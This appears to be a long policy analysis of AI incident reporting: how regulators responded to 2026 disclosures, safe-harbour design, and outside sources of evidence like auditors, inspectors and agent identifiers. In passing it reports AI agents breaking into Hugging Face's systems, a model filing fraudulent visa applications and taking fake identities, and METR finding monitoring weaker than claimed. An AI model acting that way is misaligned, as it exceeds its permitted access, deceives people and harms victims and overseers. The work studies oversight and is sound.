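Psychologists have tested trust and enforcement separately in research on tax. Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) proposed the slippery slope framework, in which people pay taxes voluntarily if they trust the tax authority, and pay because they have to if they believe it can catch and punish evasion. When both trust and the authority's power are low, compliance falls towards the level that pure self-interest would produce.

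Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler (2010) tested this by asking participants to imagine living in a fictional country. The researchers separately varied whether they described its tax authority as trustworthy and whether they described it as powerful. Participants paid more tax when the authority was trustworthy and also when it was powerful. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions, they could separate the two effects, which the aviation studies could not do.

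Batrancea and colleagues (2019) used similar scenarios with 14,509 participants in 44 countries. Trust and power each increased people's intention to comply, but together they increased it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so power makes the most difference when people distrust the authority. In an invented example, either trust or power alone might raise intended compliance from 40% to 60%, and both together might raise it to 70% instead of 80%.

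Participants described or acted out behaviour in an imaginary country, and real taxpayers have more at stake. The experiments also treated trust and power as independent. A tax office can keep much of its power after losing trust, because employers and banks tell it what people earn, but an AI regulator that relies on companies' own reports would lose some of its ability to detect concealment as soon as companies stopped cooperating.

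### The lapse of legal protection for sharing cyber threats

The United States recently removed a legal protection without changing the underlying authority. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share signs of cyberattacks, such as the address of a malicious website, with the government or each other. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act limits companies' liability, protects them from antitrust claims and keeps the shared information out of public records.

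These protections expired at the end of September 2025. Congress restored them on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm. A company sharing threat information mainly reports what attackers did, but it may also expose its own weak security, so it is partly a self-reporter.

Goodwin (2025), another law firm, relayed a forecast by some analysts and political staff that the lapse could cut sharing by 80%. Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing, which delayed the information. The effect varied between large and small companies, and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Halcyon, had promised to keep sharing quickly.

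*CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration*, a CyberScoop opinion article by the head of public policy at a cybersecurity company, made the largest claim about what actually happened. It said that sharing through formal channels had declined by more than 70%, citing preliminary data from unnamed industry groups and federal partners.

Past figures show why such a percentage needs a source and a method. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system through which participants exchange threat indicators. Its inspector general published the yearly totals in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The Act was in force in all of those years.

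| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The number of indicators fell by 92% between 2021 and 2022, mainly because one federal participant stopped sharing. It rose almost tenfold in 2024, mainly because one company joined. That company contributed more than 8 million of the year's 10.3 million indicators, so its departure would have reduced the total by more than three-quarters. A decline of 70% during the lapse could therefore mean that hundreds of companies had lost confidence in their legal position, or that one large contributor had stopped sharing for an unrelated technical reason.

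Counts of indicators also don't measure their value, since a million addresses of known malicious websites may be less useful than one early warning about a new method of attack. The number of participants is a steadier measure of willingness to share, but it had already fallen by 65% between 2020 and 2024, while the legal protection was still in force. DHS OIG blames the decline partly on inadequate government recruitment.

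Axios notes that the protections expired just as the federal government shut down. Any fall in sharing might therefore have occurred because fewer officials were at work to receive or return information. Companies also had some reason to hope that Congress would protect them retroactively, since a bill introduced in October proposed to do so. The lapse may therefore have increased the risk they saw in sharing by less than its critics assumed.

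A year later, the effects looked modest to Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group whose member companies exchange information about attacks. In October 2025 he had expected sharing to continue at a reduced level, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" despite the lack of a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

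Daniel's impression covers a year in which the protections mostly applied, so sharing could still have fallen sharply during the six-week lapse. It also reflects members who had already chosen to share. Companies considering it for the first time would be more sensitive to legal uncertainty, and if they decided against sharing, no one's figures would show a fall.

The law's future is still uncertain. The protections lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed them on 3 February 2026 until the end of September (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

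Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the information sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has demanded new limits on government pressure over online speech in return for a long renewal. Paul objects out of distrust of the government, whereas the 35 business groups that asked for the extension in November stressed legal certainty.

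### Separating trust from penalties

The table sorts the evidence by what changed for the person or company deciding whether to report. "Trust" means confidence that the authority will treat a reporter fairly and keep its promises. "Penalties" includes the chance of detection as well as fines and lawsuits.

| Evidence | What changed | Effect on reporting or compliance | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
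| Denmark, 1997 | The authority had to reveal reports | Reports halved | Mostly trust |
| Denmark, 2001 | Secrecy, immunity and a duty to report | Operational reports rose by more than 75% | Both together |
| Dutch prosecution | Controllers went on trial | Reports reportedly halved | Both together |
| EPA enforcement | Detection seemed more likely | More companies disclosed | Mostly penalties |
| Immunity for environmental violations | Disclosure became less costly | More companies disclosed | Penalties |
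| Tax scenarios | Researchers varied trust and power separately | Each raised compliance | Each separately |
| US cyber-sharing lapse | Legal protection expired during a government shutdown | No reliable estimate | Penalties, with poor measurement |

The Danish release of 1997 is the closest real case to a pure loss of trust, but pilots also had reason to fear punishment. Anyone who read a published report could use it to embarrass or sue the pilot, and the old system gave no protection from prosecution. Pilots may have stopped reporting because they felt betrayed or because they judged that reporting had become more dangerous, and the remedy might depend on the reason. A new immunity rule would address the danger, but pilots who felt betrayed might still wait to see whether the authority kept its word.

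Evidence that penalties can increase reporting comes mainly from companies, while the clearest falls in reporting were among individual pilots and, on weaker evidence, controllers. This may be because a company can treat a fine as a business cost, whereas a controller on trial may lose a career. An AI incident often involves both companies and individuals, because an engineer or nurse has to notice it and tell a manager before the company can report it. If a regulator threatened companies with larger fines for concealment and also prosecuted individual engineers, the legal department might become more willing to report while the engineers told it less.

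A regulator could separate the effects of trust and penalties by changing who receives reports while keeping the penalties the same. For example, it could randomly assign half of the hospitals that use a particular AI system to report to an independent body like NASA and the other half to report to the regulator, with the same immunity for both. If the first group reported more near misses from a similar number of consultations, fear of a fine could not explain the difference unless the hospitals doubted the promise of immunity.

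## How authorities answered AI disclosures, and proposals to protect reporting

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed AI incidents, authorities responded between July and December 2026 with talks, information requests, subpoenas and public criticism, and the European Commission prepared formal investigations. Other developers may report less if they conclude from this that disclosure mainly brings trouble. One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that limits the penalties or liability of those who report in good faith.

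### What authorities did from July to December 2026

| Date | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 July | European Commission | Talks informally with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 24 August | EU AI Office | Sends developers its first formal information requests |
| 30 September | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirms that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| 9 October | White House task force | Tells all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately |
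| By 14 October | EU AI Office | Asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the break-ins |
| 14 October | FTC | Demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | European Commission | Plans formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before making them public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* On 31 July, a Commission official said the companies would provide more information and left open whether a more formal step would follow.

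The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, three weeks after it gained its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked about general practices: how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Those companies avoided a formal demand by cooperating.

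OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated but still received requests. They had volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the resulting requests to October and reports that the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. These requests therefore seem separate from the August round, although Virkkunen has not publicly named the companies that received requests in either round.

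An information request does not accuse a company of anything, but if the company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. A formal proceeding can end in a fine for breaking the AI Act itself, so the company has more rights. A regulation that took effect on 10 August, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets the company respond in writing to preliminary findings. It also covers access to the case file and the protection of confidential information.

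Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation of either company. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act's research exemption covered the tests.

The FTC opened an investigation and later demanded documents. Accounts of when the investigation began differ. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* dates the start to the summer, while the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) relays a report that it had been under way for months. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it began before OpenAI admitted on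 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. If so, the FTC did not open the investigation in response to that disclosure.

The later demands did focus on incidents. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. It can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a frank incident report might help it show that a company's earlier safety claims were false.

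On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The next day, the White House task force called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent" and said that disclosing incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Its full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), also warned companies against late notification. The task force did not specify any penalty for companies that stay silent, and the only company it had publicly rebuked by then was one that had reported itself.

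State officials and private groups also went to court. Walker reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing press coverage of undisclosed incidents. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach the next day. On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

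### Whether companies then disclosed less

Companies disclosed more incidents in the autumn. Curi and colleagues observed on 9 October that developers had been posting more often about their models' misbehaviour over the previous weeks. Anthropic published another report that evening. Fortune counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by 16 October, and ABC News reported that the company described two more on 20 October.

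This is some evidence against an immediate collapse in disclosure, but it doesn't show that the companies remained as willing to report, because they were also searching much harder. Walker reports that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which the public had not heard about. Many may have been false alarms, but if 1% of 20,000 were real, there would be 200 incidents, compared with the 19 that OpenAI had published by mid-October.

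For example, suppose 100 events have occurred at a company. It first notices 20 and publishes 10. After a more thorough search, it has noticed 60 in total and published 15. The number of published cases has risen by half, but the reporting rate (r) has halved from 50% to 25%.

Most of OpenAI's 19 cases dated from May or June, before the formal inquiries became public, but it matters more when the company decided to report them, and outsiders seldom know that date. Anthropic's visa case is more informative. The company discovered the incidents in late September and told the government in October, after the FTC had confirmed its investigation, so the inquiry evidently did not prevent this disclosure. However, the State Department already had the false applications on file, and Anthropic could have been seriously harmed if it were caught concealing them.

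Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be open. It was preparing to go public and had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator by late October, according to a photo caption in Hoefer. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of that document, so it has reason to disclose incidents whatever it thinks of the FTC. Both companies also faced pressure from press coverage, because a journalist might have published an incident first.

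A count of published cases also doesn't measure how much each one reveals. In its 9 October report, Anthropic confirmed several incidents but did not identify the systems affected, according to Curi and colleagues. The company may have wanted to protect the organisations involved. But if companies responded to legal risk by publishing just as many incidents in less detail, the count would stay the same.

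Any chilling effect might be strongest at companies that have disclosed little so far. They have seen the FTC send its first demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are known for disclosing incidents, and the Commission prepare to investigate both. These two are also among the largest developers, so they might have attracted this attention anyway. Another developer might still conclude that keeping quiet is safer, and outsiders wouldn't know that it had withheld a report.

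Companies are unlikely to announce that they will report less, and their lawyers' advice normally stays confidential. The closest public statement came in May 2026, before any of these inquiries became public, when the Frontier Model Forum warned that reporting duties could discourage sharing.

Government officials may also be losing trust in AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and co-chairs the White House task force, has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors, according to Walker. An official who suspects companies of exaggerating the dangers might treat even a candid report as lobbying.

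The FTC may be able to answer part of the question if the companies hand over their internal incident files. It could then compare the events they noticed with those they reported, before and after the inquiries began. This would measure r directly for two companies, but it would leave out any events they never noticed.

### The case for protecting reports

Hoefer points out that an incident report becomes more sensitive as it becomes more useful. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those facts to prevent a similar failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to show that the company was careless.

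A company can meet a duty to report without revealing much. It might write that an AI agent entered another company's server on 1 March and that the access has ended. A more helpful report would add that an engineer dismissed an alert that day because the same alert had been wrong forty times that month. Other developers could learn from this detail to fix their own alerts, but the victim's lawyers could also use it as evidence of negligence. A larger fine for not reporting would encourage the company to send the first version, while legal protection might encourage it to send the more helpful one.

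The federal government's voluntary practices increase this tension because they call for companies to preserve evidence, analyse the causes and write a report after each incident. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed sharing incident information among the areas that still need work.

GovAI recommends safe-harbour pilots to encourage early and candid reports, alongside stricter measures that include mandatory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of the most serious events. Companies would also have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it. The safe harbour would make reporting less risky for companies, but they would have more to report and would face more scrutiny afterwards. A pilot makes sense because the evidence that protection increases reporting comes from other industries, such as aviation.

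The Frontier Model Forum's confidential sharing agreement already gives its members some protection. Recipients may use what members share only for listed safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. The forum also designed the system to comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

However, all six members are companies whose conduct regulators might want to examine. If OpenAI tells Google about a weakness through this system, Google may become safer, but the AI Office still does not know about it. Until the forum also shares information with governments, its system can supplement reporting to an authority but not replace it.

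GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory, while the forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. The forum argues that too many minor reports could make the important ones easy to miss, and that broad reporting duties might discourage companies from sharing early warnings with each other. The Hugging Face attack supports GovAI's position, since OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks and no authority is known to have heard about them at the time. The forum's concern about volume is reasonable, but a regulator could address it by asking for a short form for each near miss and a full analysis of only a few.

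The forum also wants deadlines that give companies time to analyse what happened. A two-stage report would largely meet this request. The company would send the basic facts within days and its analysis some weeks later, and the safe harbour would cover both.

### What a safe harbour could cover

Rules for pilots and for companies that disclose pollution suggest three kinds of protection, each with exclusions.

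| Subject | What the company would gain | What the rule would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | A lower fine, or none, for an incident it reports on time | Deliberate violations, repeated failures and serious injuries |
| Use in court | Nobody could use the report or its analysis as evidence against the company | Logs, messages and other records that existed before the report |
| Publication | The regulator would publish the lessons without naming the company | Notices to people affected and warnings about continuing danger |

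The exclusion for existing records is particularly important because without it, a company could put damaging logs in its report and then claim that nobody may use them in court. The exclusion would let a victim demand the logs and question the engineer who dismissed the alert, while still protecting the explanation that the company wrote for the regulator.

No single authority can grant all of this protection. The FTC could promise leniency to self-reporters, but that wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a private group from suing. OpenAI faced both in the autumn. Preventing disclosures from being used in court would require legislation, and a US state law might not bind federal agencies. The White House task force has taken the opposite approach, telling companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

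### Objections and replies

Critics of safe harbours worry that companies will do less to prevent incidents if they can escape fines by reporting them. This is a strong argument against complete immunity, and theory and some evidence on pollution also count against it. The argument is weaker against a partial discount, particularly if the company must still compensate victims and repair the fault. A regulator could also reduce the fine for the incident while keeping a heavy one for concealment.

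Victims might have trouble learning what happened to them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the federal practices for leaving victims exposed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents, but this advice is voluntary. A safe harbour could be stricter by protecting only companies that have told everyone affected.

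Even then, victims' lawyers would have to reconstruct the causes from raw logs, perhaps with expensive experts, when the company had already written a clear explanation. A large hospital chain might manage this, but one patient probably could not. Legislators could help by having the regulator give victims a factual summary to use in court. But that would give the company more reason to be guarded, so legislators would have to decide how much candour to give up to make claims easier.

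A safe harbour could also reward late reports. A company might conceal an incident for months and come forward only when a journalist starts asking questions. The usual answer is a deadline after which the protection lapses, but it is hard to choose when the deadline should start running. If it runs from the first alert, a company that misunderstood the alert loses its protection before it realises it has an incident to report. If it runs from the day the company confirms an incident, the company can delay confirming it. A reasonable compromise would start the clock when an employee first suspects an incident and accept an incomplete report. The regulator would still need access to the company's internal messages to check the date.

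### One invented incident under two sets of rules

On 1 March, an agent that a developer is testing uses an old password to enter a payroll company's server and reads the salary records of 2,000 people. The system raises an alert, and an engineer dismisses it. On 20 March a colleague finds the break-in in the logs. The payroll company has not noticed, and there is a 10% chance that anyone outside the developer ever will.

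The table shows what the developer would lose by reporting. The safe harbour reduces the fine and keeps the developer's written analysis out of court. Claimants might still learn about the dismissed alert from the logs, so the safe harbour reduces the cost of their claims but does not eliminate it.

| | Without a safe harbour | With a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for the incident | $2 million | $0.5 million |
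| Compensation for the loss itself | $1 million | $1 million |
| Further compensation because of the dismissed alert | $4 million | $1 million |
| Total cost of reporting | $7 million | $2.5 million |
| Average cost of silence | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Developer's choice | Stays silent | Reports |

If the developer stays silent about the break-in, its expected cost is $2.7 million. There is a 10% chance that someone else exposes the break-in, in which case the developer pays the full $7 million plus $20 million in lost business and penalties for concealment.

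In this case the safe harbour also helps the victims. They receive $2 million and can warn the people whose records the agent read, whereas without it they would have a 10% chance of receiving $5 million, or $500,000 on average. The developer is still punished, paying $2.5 million instead of an expected $2.7 million.

The critics are right about break-ins that outsiders are more likely to discover. If the chance of discovery were 30%, silence would cost the developer $8.1 million on average, so it would report even without protection. The safe harbour would then gain the authority nothing. It would cut the victims' compensation from $5 million to $2 million and the developer's total cost by almost two-thirds, giving the developer less reason to prevent the next break-in. With these figures, the safe harbour changes the developer's decision only when the chance of outside discovery is between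 about 9% and 26%.

The deadline also matters. If the safe harbour had none and the developer could always report just before someone exposed it, the developer would wait, because it would pay $2.5 million in only one case out of ten, or $250,000 on average. If protection lapsed three days after the discovery on 20 March, waiting would cost as much on average as staying silent.

The developer must also believe that the protection will hold. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a court will admit its analysis and the regulator will impose the full fine, reporting costs $3.4 million on average, so it stays silent even though the law has not changed.

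Even a trusted safe harbour doesn't make reporting cheaper than silence when outsiders are unlikely to discover the incident. If they had only a 5% chance of finding the break-in, silence would cost the developer $1.35 million on average, while a protected report would cost $2.5 million. The regulator could offer a larger discount, which would mean punishing the developer less, or find a way to make outside discovery more likely.

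## Information that does not come from the company being overseen

Tax offices rely on people to report their own income, but they check most of it against reports from others, such as employers for wages and banks for interest. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference this third-party reporting makes. The Danish tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half, and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

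Tax audits in Denmark found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* puts the evasion rate for types of income with third-party reports between 0.2% and 0.9%. Auditors can miss cash that left no record, so the true gap between third-party-reported and self-reported income may be wider. Kleven and his co-authors conclude that Danes evade little tax overall mainly because they can't, and much less because they are unwilling to cheat.

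A bank is a good source of information about a taxpayer's interest income because it keeps the records for its own business, reports on every customer whether or not anyone suspects them, and gains nothing by understating the interest it paid. The taxpayer also can't block the report. Interest is a plain number, whereas deciding whether an AI system's advice harmed a patient takes judgment. Third parties could therefore report how heavily people use an AI system, or that an agent entered a server, more easily than they could report most kinds of harm.

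### Who could play the bank's part

| Source | What it can reveal | Permission needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and their security teams | Intrusions and damage in their own systems | None | Quiet events, and often whose AI was responsible |
| Cloud providers | Who rented computing power, how much and when | The customer's, unless a law requires disclosure | What the AI did with it |
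| Government testers | How a model behaves in tests | The developer's, if the model is unreleased and no law gives access | Everyday use |
| Outside auditors | The records and staff that their contract covers | The developer's, unless a law requires the audit | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Resident inspectors | Alerts, internal records and daily decisions | None, if a law gives them access | Events at deployers, and those that left no trace inside the company |
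| Agent identifiers | Which operator is responsible for an agent | The operator's, unless a law requires them | Harm that involves no outside computer system |

Victims are the most independent of these sources, and Hugging Face's security team showed how much a victim can find. But unlike a bank, a victim may have reasons to keep quiet. A company that admits a break-in might lose customers, even if someone else's AI agent was to blame. Most victims also have no security team, and a patient who receives the wrong dose has no equivalent of a server log to examine.

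Cloud providers keep the records most like a bank's, because they bill every customer for computing power. In 2023 GovAI published a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for the US government to make these companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. A regulator might learn from a billing record that a developer's test used ten times the usual computing power one night. The record would not show that the agents in the test had entered a payroll company's server. Some developers, such as Google, are also cloud providers. Google rents out computing power and builds Gemini, so its cloud division is not a third party to Google's own tests.

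Government testers can observe a model directly. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities". The institute could publish this without waiting for Anthropic to notice it. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Even a compulsory test before release would not show how nurses in a particular hospital later use the model.

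### Auditors and who pays them

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations had objected that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory, independent audits.

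An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. A draft bill that Anthropic pitched to members of Congress would partly address this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But an evaluator could still hope that a favourable report would bring in more work.

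The evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. This duty would cover only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found that staff had ignored a series of alerts would probably not have to tell anyone in government.

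There is good experimental evidence that auditors' terms of employment affect how honestly they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a random selection of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

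The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. Measurements are also easier to repeat on a chimney than on an AI agent, because a second auditor can return to the chimney but can check the agent's past actions only if the developer kept the logs.

### Inspectors inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a way to stop AI companies from policing themselves. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

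Testing before internal use would cover models that outsiders seldom encounter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, compares inspectors working inside AI companies to the examiners in large banks and nuclear plants, and to Pentagon staff in weapons factories. It objects that outside researchers usually arrive at AI companies only after something has gone wrong. METR's staff, for instance, reached OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. An inspector already working there in May could have asked about the agents' message board while the test was still running.

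But the inspector would first have to hear about the message board. A handful of officials could not read billions of agent runs, so they would depend on alerts, meetings and what engineers chose to mention. They might also grow sympathetic to the people they worked beside every day. To limit this risk, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another site within seven years.

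The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which they consider far too long given how fast AI is advancing.

### Linking an agent to its operator

An agent identifier works somewhat like a number plate. The agent presents a code to the websites and services it uses, and a registry links the code to the company or person running the agent. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require more reliable attribution of agents. If the packages sent to RubyGems had come with such a code, RubyGems could have asked the operator about them the next day instead of waiting four months for outside researchers to name OpenAI.

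Better attribution also makes concealment riskier. In the invented payroll break-in, there was a 10% chance that an outsider would expose the developer. Suppose that figure combined a 30% chance that someone noticed the intrusion with a one in three chance that they could trace it. If identifiers raised the chance of tracing it from one in three to 90%, and the chance of noticing it stayed the same, the chance of exposure would be 27%. Silence would then cost the developer about $7.3 million on average, slightly more than the $7 million cost of reporting without a safe harbour, so the developer would report the break-in.

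Identifiers would not help the child in the hospital example, because the model only advised a nurse. They could also expose users' private information. If every website could look up who was running an agent, it could learn which user had asked about a disease or a divorce. A registry that revealed names only to investigators, and only after an incident, would reduce this problem.

### Staff as a source

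Employees know things that billing records and identifiers don't show, such as why a team let a test continue after an alert. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel.

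The protection is narrow and does not cover an engineer with other duties or a nurse who reports her hospital's software, although more general employment laws may help them. The EU's protection is broader because Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025.

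A federal discussion draft from June 2026 includes whistleblower protections from an earlier bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but Congress has not passed the draft. In its September letter, ARI listed such protections among the measures that still deserved Congress's attention.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

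The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reasons not to share sensitive information, even with a safety organisation. It could also use a confidentiality policy to remove inconvenient staff.

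The flow of information, however, depends less on who was right than on what the remaining employees believe. Employees who think the three lost their jobs for being candid with METR will be more careful with the next outside reviewer. Those who accept OpenAI's account may also become more careful, because disclosures close to the limit of what is permitted look risky.

SB 53 would probably not protect employees in such a case. The three may well have had the kind of job it covers, but METR, a private organisation, is not among the recipients the law names. To be protected, an employee would have to go to an official or a manager, even if an outside evaluator understood the problem better.

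### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals it did not intend) was low. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

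Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's review was useful because the public version alone would have given readers too favourable an impression. But METR could correct that impression only because Anthropic let it see the examples, and it could not consider any others that Anthropic might have withheld.

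How a reviewer obtains records matters as much as how many it receives. Suppose a reviewer picks 60 of a developer's past alerts at random and finds that staff handled all of them properly. If staff had mishandled 5% or more of all alerts, a random sample of 60 would include at least one mishandled alert more than 95% of the time. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. If the developer picks the 60 alerts, the reviewer can't draw this conclusion, however carefully it reads them.

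### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can record incidents without a developer's permission. Anyone can consult the database, which collects reports of harm and near harm, mostly from the news. It also accepts submissions from the public and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, encourages them with a leaderboard. The OECD monitor draws on news reports.

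*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database to study whether companies monitor their systems. The study selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and searched the reports for evidence of practices that the EU's AI Act and other frameworks call for. Companies detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers and other outsiders found the other 456.

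| Who detected the incident | Incidents | Share with at least partial evidence of EU-style monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 87.5% |
| Outsiders | 456 | 5.3% |

Chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. But the result is weak evidence on whether monitoring makes companies behave better, because the researchers used the method of detection, along with a set of keywords in the reports, to decide whether there was evidence of monitoring. An incident that a company found through its own monitoring was therefore very likely to count as one with evidence of monitoring.

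Public records also contain only some of the incidents that companies detect. If companies found 200 incidents themselves and announced only the 24 they had handled best, internal monitoring would look excellent in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias and the small size of the group. They add that companies with good monitoring may also be better run in other ways.

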